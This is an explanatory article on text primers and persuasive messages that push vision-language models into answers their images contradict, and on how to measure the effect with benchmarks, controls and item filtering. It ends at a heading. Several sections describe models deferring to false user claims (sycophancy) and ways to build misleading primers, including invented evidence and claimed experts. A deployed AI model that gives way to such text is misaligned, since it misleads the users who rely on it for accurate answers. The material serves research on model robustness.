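# Text primers that override what vision-language models see, and how their effect is measured

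## What a primer is and how it can override an image

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a description of a photograph or an answer to a question about a chart. Its answer depends on both the image and the text, so the words around a question can change the answer even when the image stays the same. A primer is text in the prompt, given before the model first answers, that favours one answer to a question about an image. If the image shows that answer to be false, the text is a contradicting primer.

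In a hypothetical test, a model is shown a photograph of a red bus parked at a kerb and asked, "What colour is the bus?" Its answer, say "red", is the unprimed baseline. The test is then repeated with the primer "The bus is blue." before the question and nothing else changed. "Blue" is the target answer, the wrong answer that the primer favours. A neutral primer of similar length and form, such as "The bus is parked.", favours no colour and serves as a control. If the model answers "blue" after the first primer but still answers "red" after the neutral one, the first primer has overridden the image.

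### From a photograph and a prompt to an answer

Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) divides a typical VLM into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. The most common encoders cut the image into small square patches and turn each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A small connecting network then converts these vectors into visual tokens, which are in the format that the language model uses for words. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a grid of 64 × 64 patches, then averages these 4,096 patches down to 256 visual tokens. The sentence "The bus is blue." takes about five text tokens.

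In many current VLMs both kinds of token then stand in one sequence, for instance the 256 from the photograph, then the primer, then the question. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the task as ordinary language modelling in which some of the tokens happen to be visual and the model generates only text. Layer by layer, the model updates the vector at each position by mixing in information from other positions, with weights that depend on the content (this is attention). From the vector at the last position it computes a score *s* for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

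p(w) = exp(s_w) / Σ_u exp(s_u)

The sum over the vocabulary is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the gap between their scores: p(red) / p(blue) = exp(s_red − s_blue). In an invented example, "red" scores 6 and "blue" scores 2 without a primer, which makes red e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as blue. A primer that adds 5 to the score of "blue" makes blue about 2.7 times as probable as red, so a model that always picks the most probable word now answers "blue". A primer that adds only 3 reduces the ratio of red to blue from about 55 to 2.7, but the model still answers "red".

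This arithmetic does not rank the photograph above the sentence, so any priority the visual tokens have was learned in training. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers two reasons why that priority could be weak. First, the language model has already learned from a huge amount of text, so language dominates the space that the two kinds of token share. Second, the usual training objective rewards predicting the right next word and has no term for preserving image content. The second reason seems overstated, because an objective that rewards right answers about pictures also rewards using the picture whenever the text leaves the answer open. However, it gives the model little practice with text that implies a wrong answer.

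*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the standard causal mask, which stops each position from drawing on later ones. If the photograph comes before the primer, the primer cannot change the vectors of the photograph's visual tokens and can act only at the text positions that draw on both. But T5Gemma 2, a relative of Gemma 3, has an encoder that works in both directions, so the primer can alter the visual tokens too.

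### Where the word "priming" comes from

The term belongs to psychology, where it names the influence of one stimulus on the handling of another. In the experiment that researchers usually cite as its origin, Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, showed 12 high-school students two strings of letters and asked them to press "yes" if both were words. The students took 855 milliseconds on average for associated pairs such as BREAD and BUTTER, and 940 for unassociated pairs such as BREAD and DOCTOR. The paper speaks of "facilitation" and never of priming, and the two strings appeared together, one above the other. The effect has held up well. Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues, in *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages*, found it in a study of 25,163 participants and 19 languages. (Several famous claims about priming and social behaviour,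 by contrast, failed in replications from 2012 onward.)

Researchers measure priming in a language model by its probabilities, because its response time isn't informative in this way. In *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020) put a single word before a sentence with a gap and measured how probable BERT, an early Google language model, made the missing word. For example, "pilot" should be more probable in "I want to become a ___" after "airplane" than after "table". Related words did raise the probability, but by less as the sentence itself narrowed down the answer, and in the most constraining sentences they often lowered it. By analogy, a primer should have the least effect when the image settles the question most clearly, though a photograph is a different kind of context from a sentence. Misra and colleagues also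 describe the closest text-only precedent for the contradicting primer, from Kassner and Schütze (2020). With "Cicero?" in front of "Platonism is named after ___", the larger BERT model filled the gap with "Cicero".

A primer's effect also depends on how the prompt presents it. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) asked GPT-3 whether a string of spaced-out letters could form a word. When the prompt introduced the preceding word explicitly ("X is a word"), the model's confidence in the right answer for four-letter words was 0.76 after a related word and 0.56 after an unrelated one. This advantage disappeared when the preceding word stood alone before the question.

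None of these single words asserts anything. The sentence "The bus is blue." makes a claim about the bus, but it also contains the word "blue", which may raise the probability that the model outputs "blue" by association alone.

### Priming in vision-language models

In VLM research the primer has often been a picture, as in *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* (2026). *Visual Priming Effect on Large-scale Vision Language Models* (Yoshida, Sakajo and colleagues, 2025) opens with an illustration that uses the incomplete sentence "I work for ___". Putting the word "iPhone" before the sentence raises the probability of "Apple" from 0.03 to 0.85, while the probabilities for a picture of an iPhone are shown as question marks. The experiments added pictures to two tasks that don't need them and had no text-primer condition, so they don't compare text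 primers with image primers.

One task had 13,307 factual questions, such as which position the ice-hockey player Roman Turek plays. The other had 1,821 sentences to classify as positive or negative. A guiding picture supported the right answer (a Wikipedia image of the subject for the factual questions, or an emoji with the right mood for the sentences), and a misleading picture suggested a wrong one. Unrelated pictures and random noise served as comparisons. The table gives the share of right answers.

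| Model | Facts, no image | Facts, guiding | Facts, misleading | Sentiment, no image | Sentiment, guiding | Sentiment, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.491 | 0.577 | 0.433 | 0.872 | 0.930 | 0.808 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 0.505 | 0.569 | 0.467 | 0.861 | 0.940 | 0.831 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.652 | 0.726 | 0.579 | 0.921 | 0.950 | 0.796 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0.530 | 0.618 | 0.461 | 0.909 | 0.998 | 0.164 |

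Accuracy always moved in the expected direction, but the probabilities did not. On the sentiment task, guiding pictures made the right answer less probable than random noise did in two of the four models. Phi-3.5's drop to 0.164 may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the model ignored the sentence and reported the mood of the emoji. A model that did this would score 1 with guiding pictures and 0 with misleading ones, which is close to what happened. Because the questions were about facts and sentences rather than images, the study shows pictures shifting answers about text, the reverse of the red bus example.

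Text can also shift a VLM's answers with no image present. In *Prompts Without Evidence*, Vu and Balloccu (2026) gave 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) written clinical records and asked whether each person had major depression. Adding material about a brain scan raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's F1 score, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1, by up to 0.58 from 0.153. Most of that gain came when the prompt merely mentioned a scan, before the researchers supplied one. The mention made a diagnosis of depression more probable for both patients and healthy controls. It appeared to favour neither answer, so primers that seem neutral also need to be checked for an effect on the model's answers.

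### False text set against an image

*How Easy is It to Fool Your Multimodal LLMs?* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues at Apple, 2024) is an early systematic test of false text against images. It introduced MAD-Bench, a set of 1,000 images, each paired with a question that conflicts with the image. In the paper's opening example, LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, correctly answered no when asked whether there was a cat in the picture, but described a cat when asked what colour the cat was.

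As in that example, most of the falsehoods are presuppositions, which a question takes for granted without stating. Of the 1,000 items, 778 ask about absent objects. The equivalent question for the bus would be "Who is driving the blue bus?" The red-bus primer instead states its falsehood outright, and the question itself assumes nothing false. The category closest to that primer, false attributes such as colour, has only 24 items, so a single item changes the category's score by about four points.

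GPT-4V resisted the false text in 82.82% of cases, GPT-4o in 82.35% and Qwen-VL-Chat in 74.24%. The other 16 models ranged from 3.85% to 50.05%. All 19 models date from 2023 or 2024, so these figures don't show how later models would perform. GPT-4o also wrote the questions and graded the answers. A manual check of 500 answers agreed with its grades 98.0% of the time, which suggests the grading was reliable but doesn't show whether the choice of questions favored GPT-4o.

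The larger difficulty is that Qian and colleagues report no run of the same items with the false part removed. A failure may therefore mean that the text overrode an image the model could otherwise interpret, or that the model could not interpret the image at all. The set also had no questions with true premises, so a model that objected to everything would have earned full marks. In their most striking result, a long instruction to check the question against the image raised MiniCPM-Llama3-v2.5's score from 18.69% to 82.25%. The model may have begun to use the image, or it may have become more likely to object. On the 32 items about counting, the same instruction lowered the scores of four of the five models that received it.

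Newer work defines its false text more precisely. For example, *When Helpful Text Hurts* (2026) separates text that supports one chosen wrong option from invented text that supports none.

### Primers, challenges, language priors and sycophancy

Qian and colleagues note that research on language models calls a similar behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with a claim because the user made it. The two ideas overlap, but a primer is text that an experimenter puts in the prompt, while sycophancy is one possible reason why the text works. Of the two other terms that are often confused with these, a challenge is also a piece of text and a language prior is a possible reason for an answer.

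A challenge disputes an answer that the model has already given. For example, the model answers "red", the user replies "No, it is blue", and the model answers again. If it repeats "red", it may be relying on the photograph or only copying its earlier answer, which is now part of its input. A primer comes before the model has answered, so there is no earlier answer to copy. The rate at which a model changes its answer when challenged therefore does not measure how often it follows primers.

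The language prior is the answer a model favours from the question and its training alone, without the image or a primer. For the colour of a bus, it could well be "red" or "yellow", because so much has been written about London buses and school buses. A model that answers correctly may therefore have made little use of the photograph. *PragMatch* (2026) reports an extreme case of reliance on text, in which every model tested except Idefics2-8B did better with the images removed. However, the text of those items contained its own cues, so the result reflects more than a language prior.

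Sycophancy depends on who makes the claim. "The bus is blue" can come from the user, a caption, or a retrieved web page. If the model answers "blue" equally often in all three cases, deference to the user doesn't explain the answer. If it does so only when the user is the source, sycophancy is the more likely explanation. The same question arises when a model's answer is challenged.

Suppose a model answers "blue" once with the primer in place. It may have misread the photograph, or its language prior may favour "blue", and in either case it could have given the same answer without the primer. The primer may also have made "blue" more likely by association, or the model may have treated it as information or deferred to the user. Many systems also pick each word at random in proportion to its probability, so an unlikely answer sometimes appears. Only further runs can distinguish these explanations.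 If the model answers "red" in 50 of 50 runs without the primer and "blue" in 40 of 50 with it, chance is not a plausible explanation. Neither a misread photograph nor a language prior can explain the change, since both were equally present in the runs without the primer. Association, information and deference all remain possible until the experimenter varies the wording and the speaker.

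## Choosing images and questions the model can answer unprimed

A primer can override an image only if the model was using the image. If the model cannot make out the colour of a bus, or would have answered "red" from its language prior alone, a switch to "blue" after the primer is not evidence that the text overrode the image.

Each test item, an image with its question, should therefore pass three checks. The model should answer correctly without the primer. It should answer wrongly or have no clear preference when the image is removed. People who look at the image should agree on the answer. The human check comes last mainly because it costs the most.

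### Correct answers that were partly luck

Running all the items once, unprimed, and keeping the ones the model gets right can make a primer look more effective than it is, because some of the right answers are lucky guesses. In a constructed example, a model faces 100 questions with two possible answers each. It reads 60 of them reliably from the image and guesses on the other 40, so one run gives 80 right answers, of which 20 are lucky guesses. The tester keeps those 80 and adds a primer that has no effect. The model guesses again on the 20 lucky items and gets about 10 of them wrong. The primer then appears to have overturned 12.5% of the model's correct answers.

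A second unprimed run on the same 80 items exposes the problem, because it produces the same 10 errors.

| Run on the 80 kept items | Wrong among the 60 it reads | Wrong among the 20 lucky guesses | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second unprimed run | 0 | 10 | 12.5% |
| Primer with no effect | 0 | 10 | 12.5% |
| Primer with an effect | 15 | 15 | 37.5% |

The primer in the last row raises the error rate by 25 points, not 37.5. The first run cannot serve as the baseline, since the tester chose the items for being right in that run. (Statisticians know this as regression to the mean.)

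A stable average doesn't show that the model answers the same items correctly each time. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated each experiment five times, and mean accuracy varied by less than one percentage point. But accuracy over all 100 items in the constructed example would also stay near 80% from run to run, even though about 20 items would switch between right and wrong each time.

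Stricter selection removes most lucky guesses. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) defines a "competent subset" of 5,969 items that the model answered correctly in all five trials. A coin-toss guess is right five times in a row once in 32, so only one or two of the 40 guessed items above would be selected. However, the prompts in those trials also contained an accurate description of the scene that supported the right answer, so a model could pass by reading the description. Five trials with only the image and the question would be a better check.

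A model that always picks its most probable word should give the same answer every time, so an unchanged second run finds no errors. A correct answer can still be lucky if it leads by so little that almost any extra sentence could reverse it. The second run therefore needs a harmless change, such as a reworded question or a neutral primer.

### One set of items per model, or one set for all

A tester comparing several models can filter the items separately for each model or keep only those that every model answers correctly. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) uses the second method, which cuts 2,000 items to 920.

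Filtering items separately for each model keeps the most items and suits a study of one model. It can distort a ranking, though, because a model that reads images better also keeps harder items. For example, model A might answer 900 of 1,000 items correctly and model B 500, all of them among A's 900. If a contradicting primer makes A wrong on 10% of the 500 shared items and 40% of its other 400, and makes B wrong on 15% of its 500, then A fails on 23% of its own items and B on 15%. A therefore looks more easily swayed, but on the shared items it fails less often than B, 10% of the time compared with 15%.

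A common set removes this distortion but introduces others. Its contents depend largely on what the weakest model can answer, and adding a model can shrink the set but never enlarge it. The remaining items are easy ones. The visual evidence is probably clearest in them too, in which case the primer's measured effect will be smaller than on the full range of items. The results also depend on which models are compared, so a later study that adds one may get a different set and different numbers.

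A tester can combine the two without extra model runs by filtering per model, reporting those results, and then recomputing the comparison between models on the shared items only.

### What models answer with the image removed

The standard control for the language prior is to send the same question without the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) did this with Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six public benchmarks. Without images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, GPT-5.1 scored 76% with images and 48% without.

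That ratio overstates how much the model can answer from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about radiology images. A model that scores 80% there with images would keep 62.5% of its accuracy without them by guessing at random. The MMMU-Pro questions had four options, so chance accounts for roughly 25 of GPT-5.1's 48 points, but the remaining 23 are still far too many for a test that assumes the model is using the images.

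The wording of the no-image control also affects the results. In the main condition, the prompt gave no sign that the image was missing, and models often answered as if they could see it. On a separate set of 200 questions asked this way, the models that Asadi and colleagues tested confidently described nonexistent visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt said that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess, GPT-5.1 became less accurate on all three benchmarks compared. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without the announcement in 23 subject categories and lower in only 5. A filter that uses only the announced version will therefore let through some items that the model can answer from text, so it is safer to run both versions.

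Asadi and colleagues also propose a filter, B-Clean, which deletes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. With three models, it kept only 23–26% of the questions in three benchmarks and changed the ranking of the models on two of them. But B-Clean again selects questions based on a single noisy run. Even if no question could be answered from its text, at least one of three models guessing independently among four options would be right on 58% of questions (1 − 0.75³), and the filter would delete those questions.

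The remaining questions are also biased, because they are the ones every model got wrong when answering from the text. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option microscopy questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on the filtered one. That is below the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests that the text was leading the model toward wrong answers on the remaining questions.

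Recording which answer the model gives without the image, and not only whether it is right, helps the tester choose a target answer for the primer. If the model has no clear preference, any wrong answer can serve as the target. If it already favours one wrong answer, the language prior adds to the effect of a primer for that answer, so the tester should either pick another target or analyse those items separately.

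Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, found that models scored much lower without images. They took 540 images from 21 public benchmarks, kept each image's original question as the "base question", and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four more about each image. Gemini wrote the "Vision-Grounded" question from the image alone, without the source text. Six open-weight models then answered all five questions with and without the image. The table gives percent accuracy on the base and Vision-Grounded questions.

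| Model | Base, with image | Base, no image | Vision-Grounded, with image | Vision-Grounded, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3 | 8.7 | 42.0 | 3.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2 | 6.7 | 15.9 | 3.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 47.2 | 7.0 | 13.2 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 45.7 | 5.6 | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.2 11B Vision | 39.8 | 5.4 | 15.2 | 2.6 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8 | 5.2 | 10.0 | 3.0 |

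Scores without images ranged from 1.5% to 9.4% across all five versions. The Vision-Grounded questions would suit a priming test poorly, even though they depend least on existing text. Five of the six models answer fewer than one in six of them correctly even with the image, so few items would pass the unprimed check. The base questions are a better source because accuracy on them falls by 34 to 61 points without the image.

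The gap between the two studies has several possible causes. Asadi and colleagues tested large closed models with extended reasoning, while Singla and colleagues ran the no-image condition only on smaller open models, partly to save money. Guessing also scores better on multiple-choice questions than on open ones. A model that replies that it can see no image scores zero, however strong its language prior. Leaked benchmark questions are probably not the whole explanation, because Singla and colleagues also took their base questions from public benchmarks.

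Newer figures vary even more. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that for 46.1% of questions from ten domains, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. Adding the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 points, depending on the domain. A figure from someone else's benchmark therefore can't replace running the control on one's own items.

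### Items that people can read

If people disagree about an image, a model that changes its answer after a primer may be resolving a real ambiguity. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested how people read 554 pairs of generated pictures, each with one ordinary picture and one with an altered count, such as a rabbit with four ears. For each picture, 25 people looked for a few seconds and chose one of four answers. The majority was right on 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. But a vote of 13 to 12 for the right answer also counts as correct, so the share of people who agree is more useful for choosing items than the majority answer.

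Human checks also catch wrong answer keys. Reviewers corrected 42.8% of the Vision-Grounded reference answers that Gemini had written for Singla and colleagues, compared with 12–22% for the other three generated versions. If the key is wrong, a correct reading of the image counts as an error, and a switch to the primer's answer could count as an improvement.

### Unusual images and the language prior

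With ordinary photographs, the language prior and the image often agree. An unusual image separates the two.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, built the benchmark ViLP on this idea. It has 300 questions with three images each. One image fits the answer that the question suggests by itself and the other two do not. Asked for the tall animal with the longest neck, most people would guess a giraffe, but the picture may show a camel or an elephant that fits the description. Luo and colleagues express the requirements as probabilities, with Q for the question and I for the image:

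- P(usual answer | Q) is high;
- P(unusual answer | Q) is low;
- P(unusual answer | Q, I) is high, and P(usual answer | Q, I) is low.

They wrote the items based on human expectations, then tested GPT-4o on the text alone. It answered correctly 71.33% of the time when the usual answer was right and 0.17% of the time when an unusual answer was right. The unusual items therefore pass the no-image check almost perfectly, at least for that model.

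ViLP also has a version that puts a "distractor fact", a statement suggesting the usual answer, before each question. For the unusual images this is a contradicting primer, and the version without facts is the unprimed baseline. Contrary to what Luo and colleagues expected, GPT-4o's accuracy on the unusual images rose from 56.00% to 66.17% with the fact, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 59.33% to 70.00%, while LLaVA-1.5-13B's fell from 41.50% to 35.33%. Of the 24 models in the results, all released by 2024, 18 did better with the fact and six did worse, though two of those six often did not answer in one word as instructed.

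Luo and colleagues suggest that the fact clarifies what the question is about. That is plausible, but they did not compare the fact with a neutral sentence. The fact may also clarify some questions and mislead the model on others, which the averages would hide. Only an item-by-item comparison would show how often the model answered correctly without the fact but incorrectly with it.

Vo and colleagues used no misleading text in their main test. They altered familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked neutral questions such as how many legs the animal has. Five models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) scored 100% on the unaltered pictures. They averaged 17.05% on a set that combined the altered pictures with optical illusions and patterned grids, and 75.70% of their answers matched what the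 researchers had predicted from prior knowledge or the surrounding pattern. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

The perfect score on unaltered pictures shows that the models know about pumas but not that they can count a puma's legs, because "four" is the right answer for a normal puma whether a model counts or remembers. An altered picture can be used in a priming test only if the model first answers the question about it correctly without a primer, and few altered pictures would pass that check for these five models.

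Newer models would answer more of the altered images correctly without a primer. Alzahrani and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning switched off. Average accuracy was 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. For the altered pictures, 39.1% of answers gave the usual count. Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones. Results also depend heavily on the subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 15.1% of altered counting items correctly and 85.1% of altered industrial ones. It scored only 60.8% on unaltered medical images, so many of its medical errors may not come from prior knowledge.

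Alzahrani and colleagues found that replacing the name of the subject in the question, for instance "parrot" with "animal", hardly changed the results. The expected count apparently came from recognising the animal in the picture. This limits the no-image control, because removing the picture also removes that recognition. A model could seem unbiased without the image and still be strongly biased toward the usual answer with it. Testing the model on a pair of images, one ordinary and one altered, can reveal this bias.

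### V-FAT: unusual images combined with misleading text

*V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) combines unusual images and misleading text in a benchmark of about 4,000 test items. The team took roughly 800 unusual images from two earlier datasets and created multiple-choice and open-ended questions at three levels.

- **Level 1:** an unusual image with a neutral question. The model sees a blue banana and has to name its colour.
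- **Level 2:** an ordinary image with text that makes a false claim about it. The banana is yellow, and the prompt calls it blue.
- **Level 3:** an unusual image with text that supports the usual answer. The banana is blue, and the prompt calls it yellow.

At each level Wang and colleagues count the share of correct answers, A, and the share of answers that match the trap, T. The trap is the wrong answer that the text or the language prior suggests. Resistance is R = 1 − T, and the Visual Robustness Score (VRS) is the harmonic mean of accuracy and resistance:

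VRS = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

A model that gives 60% correct answers and 30% trap answers has a resistance of 0.70 and a VRS of 0.65. If it gave the same share of correct answers but only 10% trap answers, its VRS would be 0.72.

The VRS works more like partial credit for wrong answers other than the trap, although Wang and colleagues present it as a penalty for following the text. Correct answers and trap answers together cannot exceed 100%, so R is never smaller than A and the VRS is never lower than accuracy. A model with 40% correct answers and no trap answers scores 0.57, while one with 50% correct answers and 50% trap answers scores 0.50. If a question offers only the true answer and the trap, R equals A and the VRS is just the accuracy. Reading A and T separately is safer.

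The table gives the accuracy of the 12 models, all from 2025, in percent.

| Model | Choice, L1 | Choice, L2 | Choice, L3 | Open, L1 | Open, L2 | Open, L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.5 | 83.1 | 77.2 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Seed 1.6 | 62.3 | 69.9 | 50.7 | 57.6 | 62.9 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.1 | 78.8 | 95.4 | 80.5 | 71.2 | 77.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.2 | 59.6 | 55.0 | 62.3 | 64.6 | 49.0 |
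| Gemma 3 12B | 54.0 | 46.4 | 40.4 | 56.6 | 60.9 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 80.1 | 77.2 | 74.2 | 70.5 | 48.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking | 75.8 | 73.8 | 74.5 | 67.7 | 44.7 | 59.9 |
| GLM-4.6V | 77.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 50.0 | 59.6 |
| InternVL3 78B | 66.9 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 63.9 | 65.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 79.1 | 74.2 | 73.8 | 67.9 | 40.4 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 80.1 | 80.1 | 78.5 | 70.5 | 45.7 | 58.9 |
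| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 80.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 | 73.5 | 56.0 | 63.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash was the most robust at Level 3, with a VRS of 0.895, and Seed 1.6 scored 0.514. Among the Qwen2.5-VL models, the average VRS rose from 0.71 at 7 billion parameters to 0.79 at 72 billion. The Thinking version of Qwen3-VL 8B averaged 0.72, slightly below the standard version's 0.75.

Level 2 is hard to interpret because the benchmark has no neutral questions about the ordinary images. GPT-5.1 scored higher at Level 2 than at Level 1, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its reliance on explicit instructions. A simpler explanation is that ordinary images are easier. The open-ended questions at Level 2 also ask the model to explain the scene under the false premise, so a model that accepts the premise is partly following instructions.

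Comparing Levels 1 and 3 better isolates the effect of misleading text, since both use unusual images and only Level 3 adds the text. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from Level 1 to Level 3 in 10 of the 12 models, by an average of 4 points over all 12. On open-ended questions, it fell in every model, by 9 points on average. These averages still include items that a model could not answer at Level 1. A tester with the individual answers could keep only the items that a model gets right at Level 1 in repeated runs, then count how many get the trap answer at Level 3.

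## False statements, hints and arguments as primers

The simplest contradicting primer states the wrong answer as a fact, such as "The bus is blue." Many published tests use longer messages that combine elements such as reasons, a claimed expert and an emotional appeal. If the model then changes its answer, nobody can tell which element caused the change.

A tester can separate the effect of each part of a primer by keeping the false sentence word for word in every version and adding one part at a time. For the red bus, the versions might look like this.

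| Feature | Primer |
|---|---|
| Bare assertion | The bus is blue. |
| Repetition | The bus is blue. The bus is blue. The bus is blue. |
| Argument | This operator paints all its vehicles blue. The bus is blue. |
| Claimed expertise | I have inspected buses for 20 years. The bus is blue. |
| Emotion | I loved riding this bus to school. The bus is blue. |
| Certainty | I am completely certain about this. The bus is blue. |
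| Length | The photograph shows a street in daytime. The bus is blue. |

The length version is needed because extra text can change answers regardless of its content. Each addition also needs a run with "The bus is parked." in place of the false sentence, because a remark about inspecting buses may affect the answer even without the false claim. The argument is an exception because its first sentence already favours blue, so the useful comparison is that sentence with and without the conclusion. Repetition puts the word "blue" into the prompt three times, so a stronger effect could come from association with the word as well as from insistence.

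### Choosing the target answer

Whether a primer changes the model's answer depends partly on which wrong answer it suggests. In the earlier example, "red" scored 6 and "blue" scored 2, so adding 5 to the score of "blue" was enough to change the answer. If "purple" scored −2, the same wording would raise it only to 3, and the primer would appear harmless because the answer would still be "red". A plausible wrong answer is therefore a harder test for the model, and rates from studies that choose wrong answers differently can't be compared directly.

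*When Helpful Text Hurts* picks the target at random from the wrong options, so some targets will be absurd. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* uses the option with the second-highest average confidence across models, measured while filtering its questions. Since every model answered the questions it kept correctly, this is usually the most tempting wrong option. The average can still hide differences between models, because one model's second choice may be another model's least likely answer.

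Open questions have no list of options, so the tester needs a rule for inventing a target. For photographs of clocks, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, usually chose the time someone would read if they confused the hour and minute hands, a mistake a hurried person might make. Rahman, Anwar and colleagues (2025), in *PENDULUM*, had people write the wrong answers by hand. Some are close to the truth, such as 78 for a parking space numbered 87. Another is a meaningless string of letters for a picture of the word "create", which a model could reject without examining the picture closely.

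A target can also be too plausible. In one item from *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, a man guides a plough behind two oxen. The right answer is "ploughing" and the target is "digging". A model that accepts "digging" may just be describing the same scene more loosely. The people who check the items should therefore also see the target and say whether the image rules it out. The best target is a wrong answer that ranks high when the model sees the image but is not already likely under the language prior.

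### ConText-VQA: four kinds of persuasion

ConText-VQA, the benchmark in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, takes its questions from A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs that require some general knowledge. The filtering left 920 questions, on which all 11 models start at 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote messages in favour of each target, using four strategies. For the ploughing scene they look like this:

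- **Repetition** insists several times that the answer is "digging".
- **Logical appeal** invents evidence, such as an image analysis that identifies the tool as a "spade-harrow" with 97% confidence.
- **Credibility appeal** speaks as an agricultural historian who recognises a form of terraced digging.
- **Emotional appeal** dwells on the strain in the man's back as he digs into stubborn earth.

The table gives accuracy after one message, in percent, for six of the models.

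| Model | Logical | Repetition | Credibility | Emotional | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.7 | 62.3 | 93.8 | 91.6 | 84.6 |
| GPT-4o | 79.6 | 26.4 | 86.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 45.4 | 75.6 | 58.7 | 79.1 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.6 | 81.8 | 59.1 | 73.9 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.5 | 59.3 | 16.6 | 23.3 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.0 | 16.9 | 16.7 | 17.5 | 16.3 |
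| All 11 models | 43.5 | 50.9 | 51.3 | 61.5 | 51.7 |

Logical appeal was the most effective strategy on average, but the ranking of strategies varies by model. GPT-4o kept 86.3% of its answers against a claimed expert but only 26.4% against repetition. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 10.5% against logical appeal and did much better against repetition.

These differences are hard to attribute to repetition, argument or authority alone. Only the sample repetition messages begin with "Actually, you are wrong", so GPT-4o may have given way to the contradiction rather than the repetition. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also instructed to include at least one invented technical detail, such as a heat map or a depth measurement, whichever strategy it was using. The claimed experts therefore give reasons as well as credentials. One geologist cites water-worn basalt and a species of lichen to argue that a mountain is a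 lake shore.

More importantly for primers, the messages come after the model's first answer, which stays in the conversation, so ConText-VQA measures how models respond to challenges. The placement may have varied, because the description of one control puts the image, the question and the persuasive paragraph together in the first message. The researchers also switched off thinking, the written reasoning that some models produce before answering, so the results don't show how these models would respond with it on.

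The persuasion continued for up to four rounds, with a new message only for questions that the model still answered correctly. Average accuracy went from 51.8% after the first round to 43.9%, 41.7% and 40.5%. Some levelling off is built into this procedure, since the easily overturned answers drop out early and a lost answer can't return. (One figure breaks that rule. LLaVA-OneVision-7B supposedly rises from 43.2% to 61.0% between the third and fourth rounds of repetition, which is probably a misprint.)

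In a control with neutral paragraphs of the same length, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still answered 97.8% of the questions correctly after one paragraph, and GPT-4o answered 99.2%. Extra length and lucky first answers together therefore explain only one or two points of the drop seen with persuasive paragraphs. In another control, the models read one persuasive paragraph followed by three neutral ones, and their accuracy after four rounds was 61.5% and 68.7%. With four persuasive paragraphs, it was 56.6% and 66.5%, so the first paragraph caused most of the drop.

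Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in confidence that leave the answer the same. The researchers measured confidence as the softmax probability of each option, with the output limited to the options. Among questions where InternVL3-8B kept the right answer through all four rounds, the share with more than 99% confidence in that answer fell from 84.9% to 38.8%. Among those it got wrong, 98.9% of the targets began with less than 25% confidence and 28.7% ended in the highest band, so confidence in some new answers was as high as it had been in the old ones.

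### PENDULUM: a hint inside the question

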